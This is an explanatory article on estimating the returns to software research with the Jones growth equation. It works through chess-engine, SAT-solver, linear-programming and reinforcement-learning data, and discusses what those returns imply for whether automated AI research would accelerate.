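# Estimating the returns to software research from historical efficiency and input data

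## What the returns to software research are and how two growth rates estimate them

The returns to software research measure how much more efficient a kind of software becomes as people put more research into it. Economists and AI forecasters write this quantity as r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If doubling the research effort behind a program lets it do the same job with half the computing, its efficiency has doubled once and r is 1. If the program needs only a quarter of the computing, its efficiency has doubled twice and r is 2. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain r the same way in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using AI researchers as the measure of effort.

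Researchers have estimated r for chess engines, programs that solve logic problems, image classifiers and language models. Most of the interest in r comes from the prospect of a feedback loop in which AI companies hand more of their research to AI systems, and better software lets the same computers run more of those systems. Whether that loop would accelerate or fade depends largely on r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Much of the work on this question, including theirs, uses the same equation from growth economics.

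### What gets doubled

Software efficiency, written A, is how many times less computing a program needs than it did at a starting date to reach the same level of performance. For example, suppose a route planner once needed eight seconds on a certain laptop to find the quickest drive across a country, and some years later a new version finds the same route on the same laptop in one second. A has risen from 1 to 8, which is three doublings. The laptop has to stay the same because any speedup from a faster one would count as hardware progress.

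For AI models, the fixed performance is usually a level of skill, and the resource is the computing used in training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a simple yardstick. The computing needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.

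A single number for A is always a simplification. A new routing method, for example, might save little on the map of one town and a great deal on the map of a continent. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, describes this as a general difficulty with software. It recommends choosing a scale on which A eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. A chess rating that rises by the same number of points each year grows only linearly, so the analyst has to convert it into a multiplier first.

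Research effort, written I, is the quantity of inputs people use to improve the software per period, such as a year. For the route planner, the simplest measure is the number of engineers. If the company went from five engineers to twenty, effort doubled twice. Inflation-adjusted spending or the number of experiments would also work, though each can grow at a different rate from headcount.

If efficiency doubles three times while the number of engineers doubles twice, dividing three by two gives an estimated r of 1.5. Whether this calculation is valid depends on how effort turns into progress.

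### The Jones law of motion

The standard model, called the Jones law of motion, is a single equation:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, the proportion by which A is rising per year at a given moment. The right-hand side shows two things that affect this rate.

The first is I^λ, the response to current effort. If λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many engineers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some engineers try the same idea in parallel or wait for each other's results, which makes λ less than 1. At λ = 0.75, doubling the engineers multiplies the pace by 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

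The factor A^(−β) has the opposite effect, slowing growth as efficiency rises, because people tend to find the easy improvements early and each further gain takes more work. If β (beta) is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate a given team can achieve to 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, of what it was. If β were zero, improvements would never get harder to find. The remaining symbol, θ (theta), is a constant that sets the overall speed and accounts for the choice of units, such as engineers or engineer-hours, but doesn't affect r.

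The returns are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. With the values above, the ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. When the company doubles its engineers, the pace rises by a factor of 1.68. As efficiency climbs, improvements get scarcer and the pace slows, returning to its old level once A has risen by a factor of 2^1.5, about 2.8. One doubling of effort therefore produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency before the boost wears off.

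Notation varies between papers. Cunningham and colleagues write the equation with dA/dt alone on the left, so the exponent on A becomes 1 − β. Their "return to research" is still λ/β.

The equation comes from a dispute about economic growth. In an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer, β is 0 and λ is 1, so a country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized economies contradict this "scale effect", and he modified the model so that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied the idea to particular industries and products, measuring research effort as research spending deflated by wages. They found effort rising and output per researcher falling in nearly every case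 they studied. Computer chip density has kept doubling at a constant pace, but this takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is the pattern expected when β is above zero.

### Dividing the two growth rates

Suppose that efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, at constant rates g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the Jones equation is then a constant, so the right-hand side must hold still as well: the drag from rising A exactly cancels the push from rising I. Taking logarithms of the right-hand side and differentiating with respect to time gives

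$$\lambda\, g_I - \beta\, g_A = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}.$$

This is the growth-ratio estimate. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method, and they consider it fit for back-of-the-envelope work.

Suppose the efficiency of a program doubles every 12 months, while the number of researchers working on it doubles every 18 months. These two figures are enough to estimate r. Over three years, efficiency doubles three times and the number of researchers doubles twice, so r = 3/2 = 1.5. When r is calculated directly from the doubling times, the order of division is reversed (18/12) because a shorter doubling time means faster growth.

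Published figures come as doubling times, yearly factors ("three times a year") or log points per year. The formula uses log points per year, which are continuous growth rates. The rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, or 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time in years.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.00 | 1.386 |
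| 9 months | 2.52 | 0.924 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 0.462 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.347 |
| 36 months | 1.26 | 0.231 |

The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 over seven years equals 0.94 log points a year, which is a yearly factor of about 2.5 and a doubling time of roughly nine months. In the invented example, dividing the log growth rates gives 0.693/0.462, again 1.5. Dividing the ordinary percentage growth rates, 100% a year for efficiency and 59% for the workforce, would wrongly give 1.7. This error is very small for an economy that grows by a few percent a year, but software efficiency grows fast enough for it to matter.

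The ratio yields r without knowing λ or β, which helps because historical data rarely determine those two. Doubling both exponents leaves r unchanged, and on a steady exponential path the data fit either pair equally well. Separating them requires periods in which effort and efficiency moved differently. Erdil and colleagues show that such periods can be scarce. In a series for American productivity and research effort, the two move so closely together that 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. The same series is still enough to estimate r. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

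Dividing one growth rate by another gives a number for any two growing series, even unrelated ones. If the chosen measure of effort had no influence on progress (λ = 0), the division would still produce a plausible-looking estimate, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

### Yearly effort and accumulated effort

Real fields often stray from steady exponential growth, and the solution of the Jones equation shows what goes wrong when they do. Multiply both sides by A^β. The left-hand side becomes the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Write A₁ for the efficiency at one date, t₁, and A₂ for the efficiency at a later one, t₂. Adding up between the two dates gives

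$$A_2^{\beta} = A_1^{\beta} + \theta\beta \int_{t_1}^{t_2} I^{\lambda}\, dt.$$

So A^β rises in proportion to accumulated effort, with each moment's effort raised to the power λ before it enters the sum.

If a team stays at ten people and β = 0.5, the square root of A goes up by the same amount every year. If A starts near zero and reaches 1 after the first year, it is 4 after the second, 9 after the third and 16 after the fourth. Efficiency keeps rising, but the factor by which it grows each year falls from 4 to 2.25 to 1.78.

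This team's yearly effort didn't grow, so calculating its efficiency doublings per doubling of effort from the ratio of growth rates would require dividing by zero. Its accumulated person-years doubled between the first and second years, and again between the second and fourth. A rose fourfold each time, so efficiency doubled twice per doubling of accumulated effort. This count of 2 is 1/β, which equals r only when λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, the true r is 1.5, so the count is too high.

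Returns per doubling of yearly effort equal returns per doubling of cumulative effort when effort grows exponentially at a steady rate. For example, if yearly effort has doubled every 18 months for a long time, cumulative effort also doubles every 18 months, because recent years make up most of the total.

Off that path, the ratio can err in either direction. It understates r when headcount surges after a long period of little growth, because efficiency takes time to respond, and overstates r when hiring stops after a boom, because efficiency keeps rising while headcount stays flat. Erdil and colleagues show that the naive method works well if effort rises throughout and λ is large, since the latest and largest efforts then outweigh all earlier ones. With a small λ, old effort counts for nearly as much as new. They warn that in realistic cases the naive estimate can differ from a more careful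 one by a factor of three or more.

### Why the value 1 matters when AI does the research

In the historical data, people do the research, and their number depends on hiring budgets. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case in which AI takes over entirely. AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, and nothing else limits progress. Let A stand for the efficiency with which those computers run AI researchers. Doubling A lets the same machines do twice as much research, so effort is no longer independent of progress: I = cA. Put that into the Jones equation and it becomes

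$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The sign of λ − β now determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. If λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency adds less to the research workforce than the next gain requires, so growth slows.

If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 (r = 1.5), each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. The first four take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. These intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about six years and three months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Swapping the exponents gives r = 0.67, and each doubling then takes longer than the one before, with the first four taking 12, 14.3, 17.0 and 20.2 months.

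No program can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before the six years are up. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a routine already running at half its theoretical maximum efficiency can double only once more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accordingly describe progress as accelerating for as long as r stays above 1.

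The threshold depends only on r, but the speed also depends on the sizes of λ and β. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and the runaway date moves from about six years away to about fifteen. A growth-ratio estimate cannot distinguish these two cases, so a timetable also requires a value of λ or β from another source.

The threshold of 1 also applies only to this simple case. Epoch AI notes that the model assumes thinking alone drives progress. Software researchers also run experiments, and if better software does little to reduce the computing those experiments need, the model overstates the chance of runaway growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a simulation that keeps research labor proportional to the level of software but adds a fixed amount of computing for experiments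 as a second input. The threshold for r can also be lower than 1. In a model of a whole economy, where output pays for more capital and capital supplies the research effort, Erdil and colleagues find that runaway growth needs only r + α above 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital.

The substitution I = cA requires the efficiency of running AI systems, but some historical series measure the efficiency of training them. Cunningham and colleagues account for this difference by multiplying r by two factors: how much AI capabilities rise when training efficiency rises, and how much research effort rises when capabilities do. Acceleration requires the product of all three to exceed 1. If a doubling of training efficiency added only half a doubling of research effort, r would have to be above 2.

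## Chess engines: the estimate with the most data

Stockfish is an open-source chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers continually measure the effect of their changes and publish the results, so there is a detailed record since 2013 of both its efficiency and the work behind it. Few other kinds of software have a comparable record. Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish's record for their most detailed estimate of r, 0.825. Epoch AI, where the three authors worked, gives this estimate more weight than those for other software because the data are better. But dividing the two growth rates for the same program gives about 2.4, well above the threshold of 1.

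### Turning chess ratings into efficiency

Chess programs, like human players, have Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the score of a match, and a lead of 50 points means an expected score of about 57%. To get from ratings to efficiency, Erdil and colleagues needed an exchange rate between Elo points and computing. One exists because a chess program plays better when it has longer to think, so any gain in Elo is equivalent to some speedup. For a gain of ΔE points they set

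$$\frac{A_2}{A_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta E}{142.987}\right).$$

With this formula, doubling efficiency adds about 99 points. For example, the Stockfish blog reports that version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15. This is a factor of exp(50/142.987), or 1.42, so version 16 plays as well as version 15 would on a computer 42% faster. Version 17 gained up to 46 more points, a factor of 1.38. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.96, or nearly one doubling over the two releases.

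A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant 142.987. It apparently comes from a measurement reported in *Useful data*, a page of the developers' wiki. Making the program 1% faster gained 1.43 points in games with about a minute per player. The wiki recommends that rate only for speedups of up to about 5%. The study applies it to a decade in which efficiency, calculated with the same formula, rose more than a hundredfold.

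### Tests as the measure of effort

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform that Stockfish's developers use to try out changes. A developer submits a modified version, and Fishtest runs games between it and the current version on many computers at once. According to the Stockfish documentation, measuring small differences between top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. Even a change that makes the program just 1% faster has nearly an 85% chance of passing the test in longer games.

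The input I is the number of tests per day, so it doubles if the same developers submit twice as many tests. An r of 0.825 therefore means that efficiency doubles 0.825 times for each doubling of daily tests. If the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, the returns per doubling of developers would be higher. Each test also counts equally, whether it makes a small adjustment to one parameter or introduces a new way of searching for moves.

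### Adding noise and jumps to the Jones law

The Jones equation describes a smooth curve, but Stockfish's measured efficiency varies unevenly from one measurement to the next. It also jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network that estimates how good a position is. Computer Chess Index (2026), a site that rates engines, puts the first release with the network 105 points above its predecessor in long games and 168 points above in short ones.

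Erdil and colleagues therefore modeled progress as partly random. In the smooth equation, A^β rises by a fixed amount for each unit of accumulated effort, with effort raised to the power λ. In their version, each unit adds a random amount, which is usually small, sometimes slightly negative and very rarely large. More tests per month mean more random draws, so effort still determines the average pace of progress.

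The next choice is the distribution of the draws. With a normal bell curve, a leap like the one in 2020 would be almost impossible, and fitting the model would distort the estimates of λ and β to accommodate it. They used stable distributions, a wider family that includes the bell curve but also allows rare, very large values. They allowed only upward jumps and estimated from the data how common large jumps are.

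They then fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which works as follows:

1. Pick trial values for λ, β and the numbers that describe the randomness.
2. For each pair of successive measurements, calculate how probable the observed change in efficiency was, given the tests run in between.
3. Multiply these probabilities together to get the likelihood of the whole record.
4. Repeat with other values, and keep the set with the highest likelihood.

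The record has about 255 measurements, roughly one every two weeks. The short intervals help because the calculation treats A as constant within each one.

| Quantity | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling the number of daily tests makes progress about 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency slows progress to about 72% of its previous pace. The standard errors come from refitting the model to 100 varied versions of the data. The range within two standard errors of 0.825 is roughly 0.5 to 1.1, which is clearly above zero but includes values of r above 1.

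Unlike the American productivity series, the Stockfish data can separate λ from β, because tests and efficiency did not rise in lockstep. The data can also be used to check whether the chosen input matters at all, which the growth-ratio estimate cannot do. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so that tests have no influence on progress. If λ were zero, an improvement in fit as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). The same comparison for American productivity gives p = 0.13, which is too weak to establish that the input has any influence.

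They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the record and used them to predict the rest. The model with tests did better by 2.79 nats, a logarithmic unit, meaning it assigned the unseen measurements about 16 times the probability that the other model did. This is a modest advantage over about fifty measurements. They deliberately split the record after the 2020 leap. If the leap had been in the later portion, the comparison would have depended on which model happened to allow for large jumps.

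### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

Over the study period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55% a year and the number of tests by about 23%. The growth-ratio estimate is therefore 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

The two disagree because the ratio equals r only on a steady path. If r is 0.825 and tests grow by 23% a year, efficiency should eventually grow by 0.825 × 23%, or about 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency grew almost three times as fast. According to the fitted model, the project was still in an early phase when improvements came easily, and efficiency growth was slowing toward the steady rate.

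Solving the Jones equation gives a rough idea of how much growth would slow. With the fitted exponents, no noise or jumps, and efficiency rising by an average of 0.55 log points a year over ten years, growth starts at about 1.6 log points a year, falls to 0.43 after five years and reaches 0.30 after ten. Someone who divides the average growth rates treats the fast early growth as if it could continue indefinitely.

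The small value of λ widens the gap because old tests then count nearly as much as recent ones. The 2020 jump may also widen it, because it counts in full toward the 55% average, whereas the fitted model can attribute it to rare luck.

The case for 0.825 over 2.4 therefore depends on whether Stockfish's progress slowed as the fitted model implies, which depends on how well the Elo formula tracks efficiency over time.

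### What an Elo point is worth

The estimate of r depends on the conversion rate between Elo and computing. Efficiency enters the model only as A^β, so squaring every value of A and halving β would leave the model's predictions unchanged while doubling r. r is therefore inversely proportional to the number of Elo points per doubling of efficiency. At 99 points per doubling, r is 0.825. At 82 points, the same data would give an r of 1.

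Estimates of the exchange rate vary by more than that. For games with about ten seconds per player, the developers' wiki gives 2.10 points per 1% speedup, or about 146 points per doubling, which would lower r to 0.56. In a 2021 online discussion of chess engines, one participant suggested about 70 points per doubling for typical play, which would raise r to 1.17, though another thought 70 was on the high side.

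Using a single exchange rate for the whole decade is also a problem because the true rate seems to have fallen. The Stockfish developers ran a tournament of very short games in which each version also played with a 20% difference in thinking time. With one set of openings, this difference was worth 38 points for version 7 but only 24.5 for version 15. Its value also fell with two other sets of openings, by about a fifth in one and a third in the other.

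One reason is that strong engines rarely beat each other. The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is convincingly better, but the draws keep the Elo difference to about 60 points. As draws become more common, a given improvement in efficiency adds fewer Elo points. The formula would then understate recent progress relative to early progress, making steady growth in efficiency appear to slow.

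Matches with unequal computing do not need the formula, because the tester gives the older version more computing until the two are level. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) did this for Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much computing. The developers' own tests had put the gap between them at 631 points, which the formula converts to a factor of 83. According to the developers' wiki, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much thinking time to keep up with Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The figure of 16 seems to be an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the published results is eightfold and Stockfish 17 was still ahead.

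| Versions compared | Elo gap | Efficiency gain from the formula | Extra computing the older version needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 (2013 to 2021) | 631 | 83 times | 32 times |
| Stockfish 14 and 17 (2021 to 2024), one-minute games | 164 | 3.1 times | about 16 times |

The formula gives growth of 0.55 log points a year in the earlier period and 0.36 in the later one, a clear slowdown. The direct matches show no slowdown, with growth of 0.43 in the earlier period and 0.56 in the later one. The later number uses the sixfold figure, which is the fairest comparison because Hippke used short games. The one-minute games would give 0.87.

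This weakens the argument for preferring 0.825 to the growth ratio. If efficiency grew at a roughly steady pace, β is smaller than the fitted value and r is larger, possibly well above 1. Two comparisons made under different conditions aren't enough to determine how much larger r is, and the earlier one includes the large gain from the neural network. Faster growth in testing after 2021 could also have sustained progress despite diminishing returns.

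Ratings published since the study are hard to interpret for the same reason. On Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained only 20 points in long games between version 16 in June 2023 and version 18 in January 2026. Either a real slowdown or an increase in draws could explain this pattern.

### Adaptation to bigger computers

Some of Stockfish's progress may have depended on computers getting faster. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguished software that is better on any machine from software that is better suited to large ones. Developers design for the computers of their day, so part of a new engine's advantage may come from methods that help only when it can examine many positions. This matters for forecasts of what software research could achieve on a fixed stock of hardware, where the gains from adapting to larger machines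 would run out.

Christiano proposed two matches to separate these effects. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. This measures progress on the task the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computing the old engine needs to catch up. This measures the same progress plus the benefit of adaptation. If the new engine needs a hundredth of the computing in the first match, but the old one needs 10,000 times as much in the second, adaptation accounts for the extra factor of 100.

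Hippke's results for Stockfish 3 and 13 are similar whether the older version gets more computing or the newer one gets less. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth as much. However, the second figure comes from only ten games, and all the games were short.

The contrast is much larger over a longer period. Hippke also tested Rebel 6.0, a leading engine of the 1990s, on a modern machine. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 points behind. Stockfish 13 could match it while examining one eight-hundredth as many positions per move. Rebel had gained about 274 points from some 200 times more computing, or 36 points per doubling. At that rate it would need about 26 more doublings to catch up, or tens of millions of times more computing. This extrapolation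 is crude, and the ratings come from different lists, but it shows how much a measure of software progress can depend on the computing power used to measure it.

Stockfish 14 and 17 show a smaller version of this effect. The newer version's advantage is worth a factor of 6 in ten-second games and 16 in one-minute games, so its improvements help more when it has more computing to use. The logarithm of the gain is about 1.5 times as large in the longer games, and an r calculated from those games would also be about 1.5 times as large if nothing else changed.

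Modern engines also play very well on old machines, so adaptation can't explain all of the progress. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke reports that Stockfish 8 drops from about 3,400 points to about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 home computer. He estimates that the engine would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, on a machine available in 1994.

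### One project, and effort that follows promise

The Fishtest count covers only one project, but Stockfish also benefits from work done elsewhere. Its developers use data from Leela, a separate chess engine built around neural networks, and I does not include the effort spent on Leela. Erdil and colleagues note that an analyst could reasonably count either the people working on leading engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, so the choice can change r considerably.

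Focusing on one engine also affects the measure of progress. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* follows the best engine of each year, whoever made it. The lead passed from Rybka to Houdini, Komodo and then Stockfish and its relatives. Between 2013 and 2021 the top rating rose by 337 points, about half the 631 points Stockfish gained in its own tests over nearly the same years. Much of that difference arises because Stockfish's developers test it against other versions of itself, which tends to exaggerate gains. On a list with many different opponents, Stockfish 3 and 13 are only 379 points apart. The study's exchange rate also comes from Stockfish playing itself, so some of the exaggeration should cancel out.

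Progress may also partly drive testing. When a promising method appears, developers have more ideas to try and submit more tests, so testing and efficiency rise together even if the additional tests contribute little. Economists call this problem endogeneity. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the number of tests, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable candidate. They conclude that their estimate of how strongly progress responds to testing could be too high or too low, and that correcting for endogeneity might overturn the finding that tests matter.

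## SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning: estimates from one data point each

Erdil and colleagues had about 255 measurements of efficiency for Stockfish. For several other kinds of software they had only one data point each, the average rate at which efficiency doubled over a period of years. They combined each rate with a count of researchers and loose assumptions about λ and β. The median r was 3.54 for SAT solvers, 1.08 for linear programming and 1.58 for reinforcement learning. The same method gave 1.44 for computer vision. The SAT solver figure is the highest, but nobody directly measured the efficiency gain it is based on.

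### Old solvers on new computers

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and finds values that meet all of them, or shows that none exist. A hospital could describe its rota this way, with a variable for "Ann works on Monday" and conditions such as "Ann or Ben works on Monday". A hundred variables have about 10^30 possible combinations of values, far too many to try one by one. Solvers of the early 1990s guessed a value, worked out its consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. Most later solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, so they can avoid similar dead ends.

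*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared two decades of improvement in solvers with two decades of improvement in computers. It tested three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
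|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved slightly more problems on average than the old solvers on the new computer, 94 against 80. The teams tied at 124 if we count every problem that at least one team member solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

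### From a tie to a two-year doubling

To turn this result into an efficiency gain, suppose the 2019 computer is H times as fast as the 1999 one, and the new solvers are A times as efficient as the old ones. If upgrading only the computer allows about as many problems to be solved as upgrading only the solvers, A must roughly equal H.

The experiment did not measure H, so Erdil and colleagues took it from the classic form of Moore's law, in which hardware efficiency doubles every two years. They assumed that SAT solvers had improved at the same rate from 1997 to 2018. That rate is 0.347 log points a year, which compounds to a gain of about 1,400 times over the 21 years.

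However, individual programs did not speed up that much, because much of the hardware progress went into extra processor cores and the solvers in the challenge used only one. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same optimization software on a Pentium III, the type of processor in the 1999 computer, and on a recent desktop machine, which was only about 20 times as fast. A 20-fold speedup over twenty years is a doubling every 4.6 years, or 0.15 log points a year. If H was similar for SAT solvers, the tie implies less than half the growth in efficiency that the estimate of r assumes.

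The comparison is imperfect because the machines and programs differed, and "at least as much" allows for faster software progress. But earlier evidence suggests that two years may be too short. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace of fields including chess and SAT. She found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, and suggested treating even these figures as optimistic.

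### How the choice of problems affects SAT progress

The choice of the 200 problems also affected the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver could finish nearly every problem in it in under a second, and they rejected recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. They chose problems of intermediate difficulty and warned that their findings might not apply to other collections. Erdil and colleagues note that efficiency has doubled faster than every two years on some SAT problems and much more slowly on others.

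As with chess engines, the improvement from a better algorithm can look much larger when the software has more computing power to use. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of several generations in a uniform style, which makes the algorithms easier to compare. On the 1999 computer, his basic backtracking solver handled 6 of the 200 problems and his solver that learns from contradictions handled 31. On the 2019 computer, they handled 4 and 98.

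The estimate also depends on which old solvers are chosen. Grasp, from 1996, and siege, from 2003, both already learned from contradictions. Grasp solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege went from 37 to 93. Satz, a backtracking solver from 1998, solved only 9 on the new computer. A hardware team made up of solvers like Satz would have solved far fewer problems, and the same method would have credited software with far more progress.

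### Ninefold progress in linear programming

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A farmer might use it to choose how many acres of each crop to plant for the highest profit, given limited land, water and labor.

Koch and colleagues measured speedups in linear programming directly, which the SAT challenge did not do. They ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. On the 56 of 60 problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about nine times as fast on average. A ninefold speedup over 20 years is a doubling every 6.3 years, or 0.110 log points a year, the rate Erdil and colleagues used.

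The average depends on leaving out problems that the old solvers could not finish. This matters more for mixed-integer programming, a harder variant in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Koch and colleagues found a speedup of about 50 times for it, but 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection could not be solved by any old solver within a day. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes. Including them requires assuming a time for the old solvers. If that time is the time limit, the speedup on the collection is 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit. Using the longer limit would raise a growth-ratio estimate of r by about 60%.

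Hernandez and Brown report that efficiency on an older collection of mixed-integer problems doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They caution that the head of a company that sells solvers designed the test and had an incentive to show large gains.

Software settings can also change the results. In tests for *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026), the commercial solver CPLEX solved 21 of 49 linear programs for electricity networks under the benchmark's settings, and all 49 with two optional processing steps switched on.

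The 20-year average also doesn't include later changes in method. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors in 2020. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes one that does, and at moderate accuracy it is three to four times as fast as an earlier solver of the same kind.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of samples

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for instance by playing a video game many times. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured sample efficiency, which is one divided by the number of samples (here, game frames) that a program needs to reach a fixed score.

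The fixed score came from DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Using training curves from published papers, Dorner found that the sample efficiency of the best method doubled about every 11 months from 2015 to 2019, or 0.756 log points a year. When the scores of three later systems were the target, the doubling time ranged from 10 to 18 months. For simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, it ranged from about 4 to 24 months.

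A program can learn more from each frame by updating its neural network more often, but this takes more computation. Dorner describes a case in which such tuning improved sample efficiency more than tenfold without a new learning method, while computing per sample rose as much as 32-fold. Later progress has also relied on bigger networks. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, reports above-human scores from little game experience, achieved partly by scaling up the network. The reinforcement-learning estimate therefore measures returns in samples, and the same research may have produced smaller returns in computing.

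### Counting authors

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting unique authors in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications that labels papers by subject. They used the labels "boolean satisfiability problem", "linear programming" and "reinforcement learning". Dividing efficiency growth by their growth-ratio estimate of r gives the growth in authors. For SAT it is 0.347/4.17, or about 8% a year.

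| Field | Efficiency growth (log points per year) | Implied growth in authors | Growth-ratio estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 0.347 | 0.083 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 0.110 | 0.073 | 1.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.756 | 0.455 | 1.66 |

SAT solvers have the highest r, even though reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast, because the number of SAT authors grew slowly. It doubled about every eight years, while efficiency supposedly doubled every two years.

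A small denominator also makes the ratio sensitive to errors in the count. If SAT effort grew by 12% a year, r would be about 2.9, and if it grew by 4%, r would be about 8.7. For reinforcement learning, an error of the same number of percentage points would change r only to between about 1.5 and 1.8.

Errors of this size are plausible. A mathematician who proves one theorem about satisfiability counts as much as someone who spends all year building solvers. Programmers at solver companies don't count unless they publish, and Koch and colleagues note that outsiders don't know exactly which features those companies added. Defining the field more narrowly or broadly could change the growth rate, and Erdil and colleagues say they had too little data to choose between definitions.

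### Updating on a single average

A single average cannot determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and shifts probability toward the values that best predict the data. The result is called the posterior.

For both λ and β they chose a half-Cauchy prior, which has the density

$$p(x) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)}, \qquad x > 0.$$

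The distribution has a median of 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 12.7. Since r is λ divided by β, its prior also has a median of 1. The central 90% of that prior runs from 0.027 to 37.5, so it constrains r very little.

The update uses a version of the Jones equation with random noise to calculate the probability of the observed rise in efficiency for each combination of parameter values, given the author counts. The number of SAT authors grows by 8% a year, so an r of 0.1 would lead to long-run efficiency growth of less than 1% a year, and an r of 30 would lead to about 250%. The assumed growth is about 35%, so both values become less probable.

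| Field | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |

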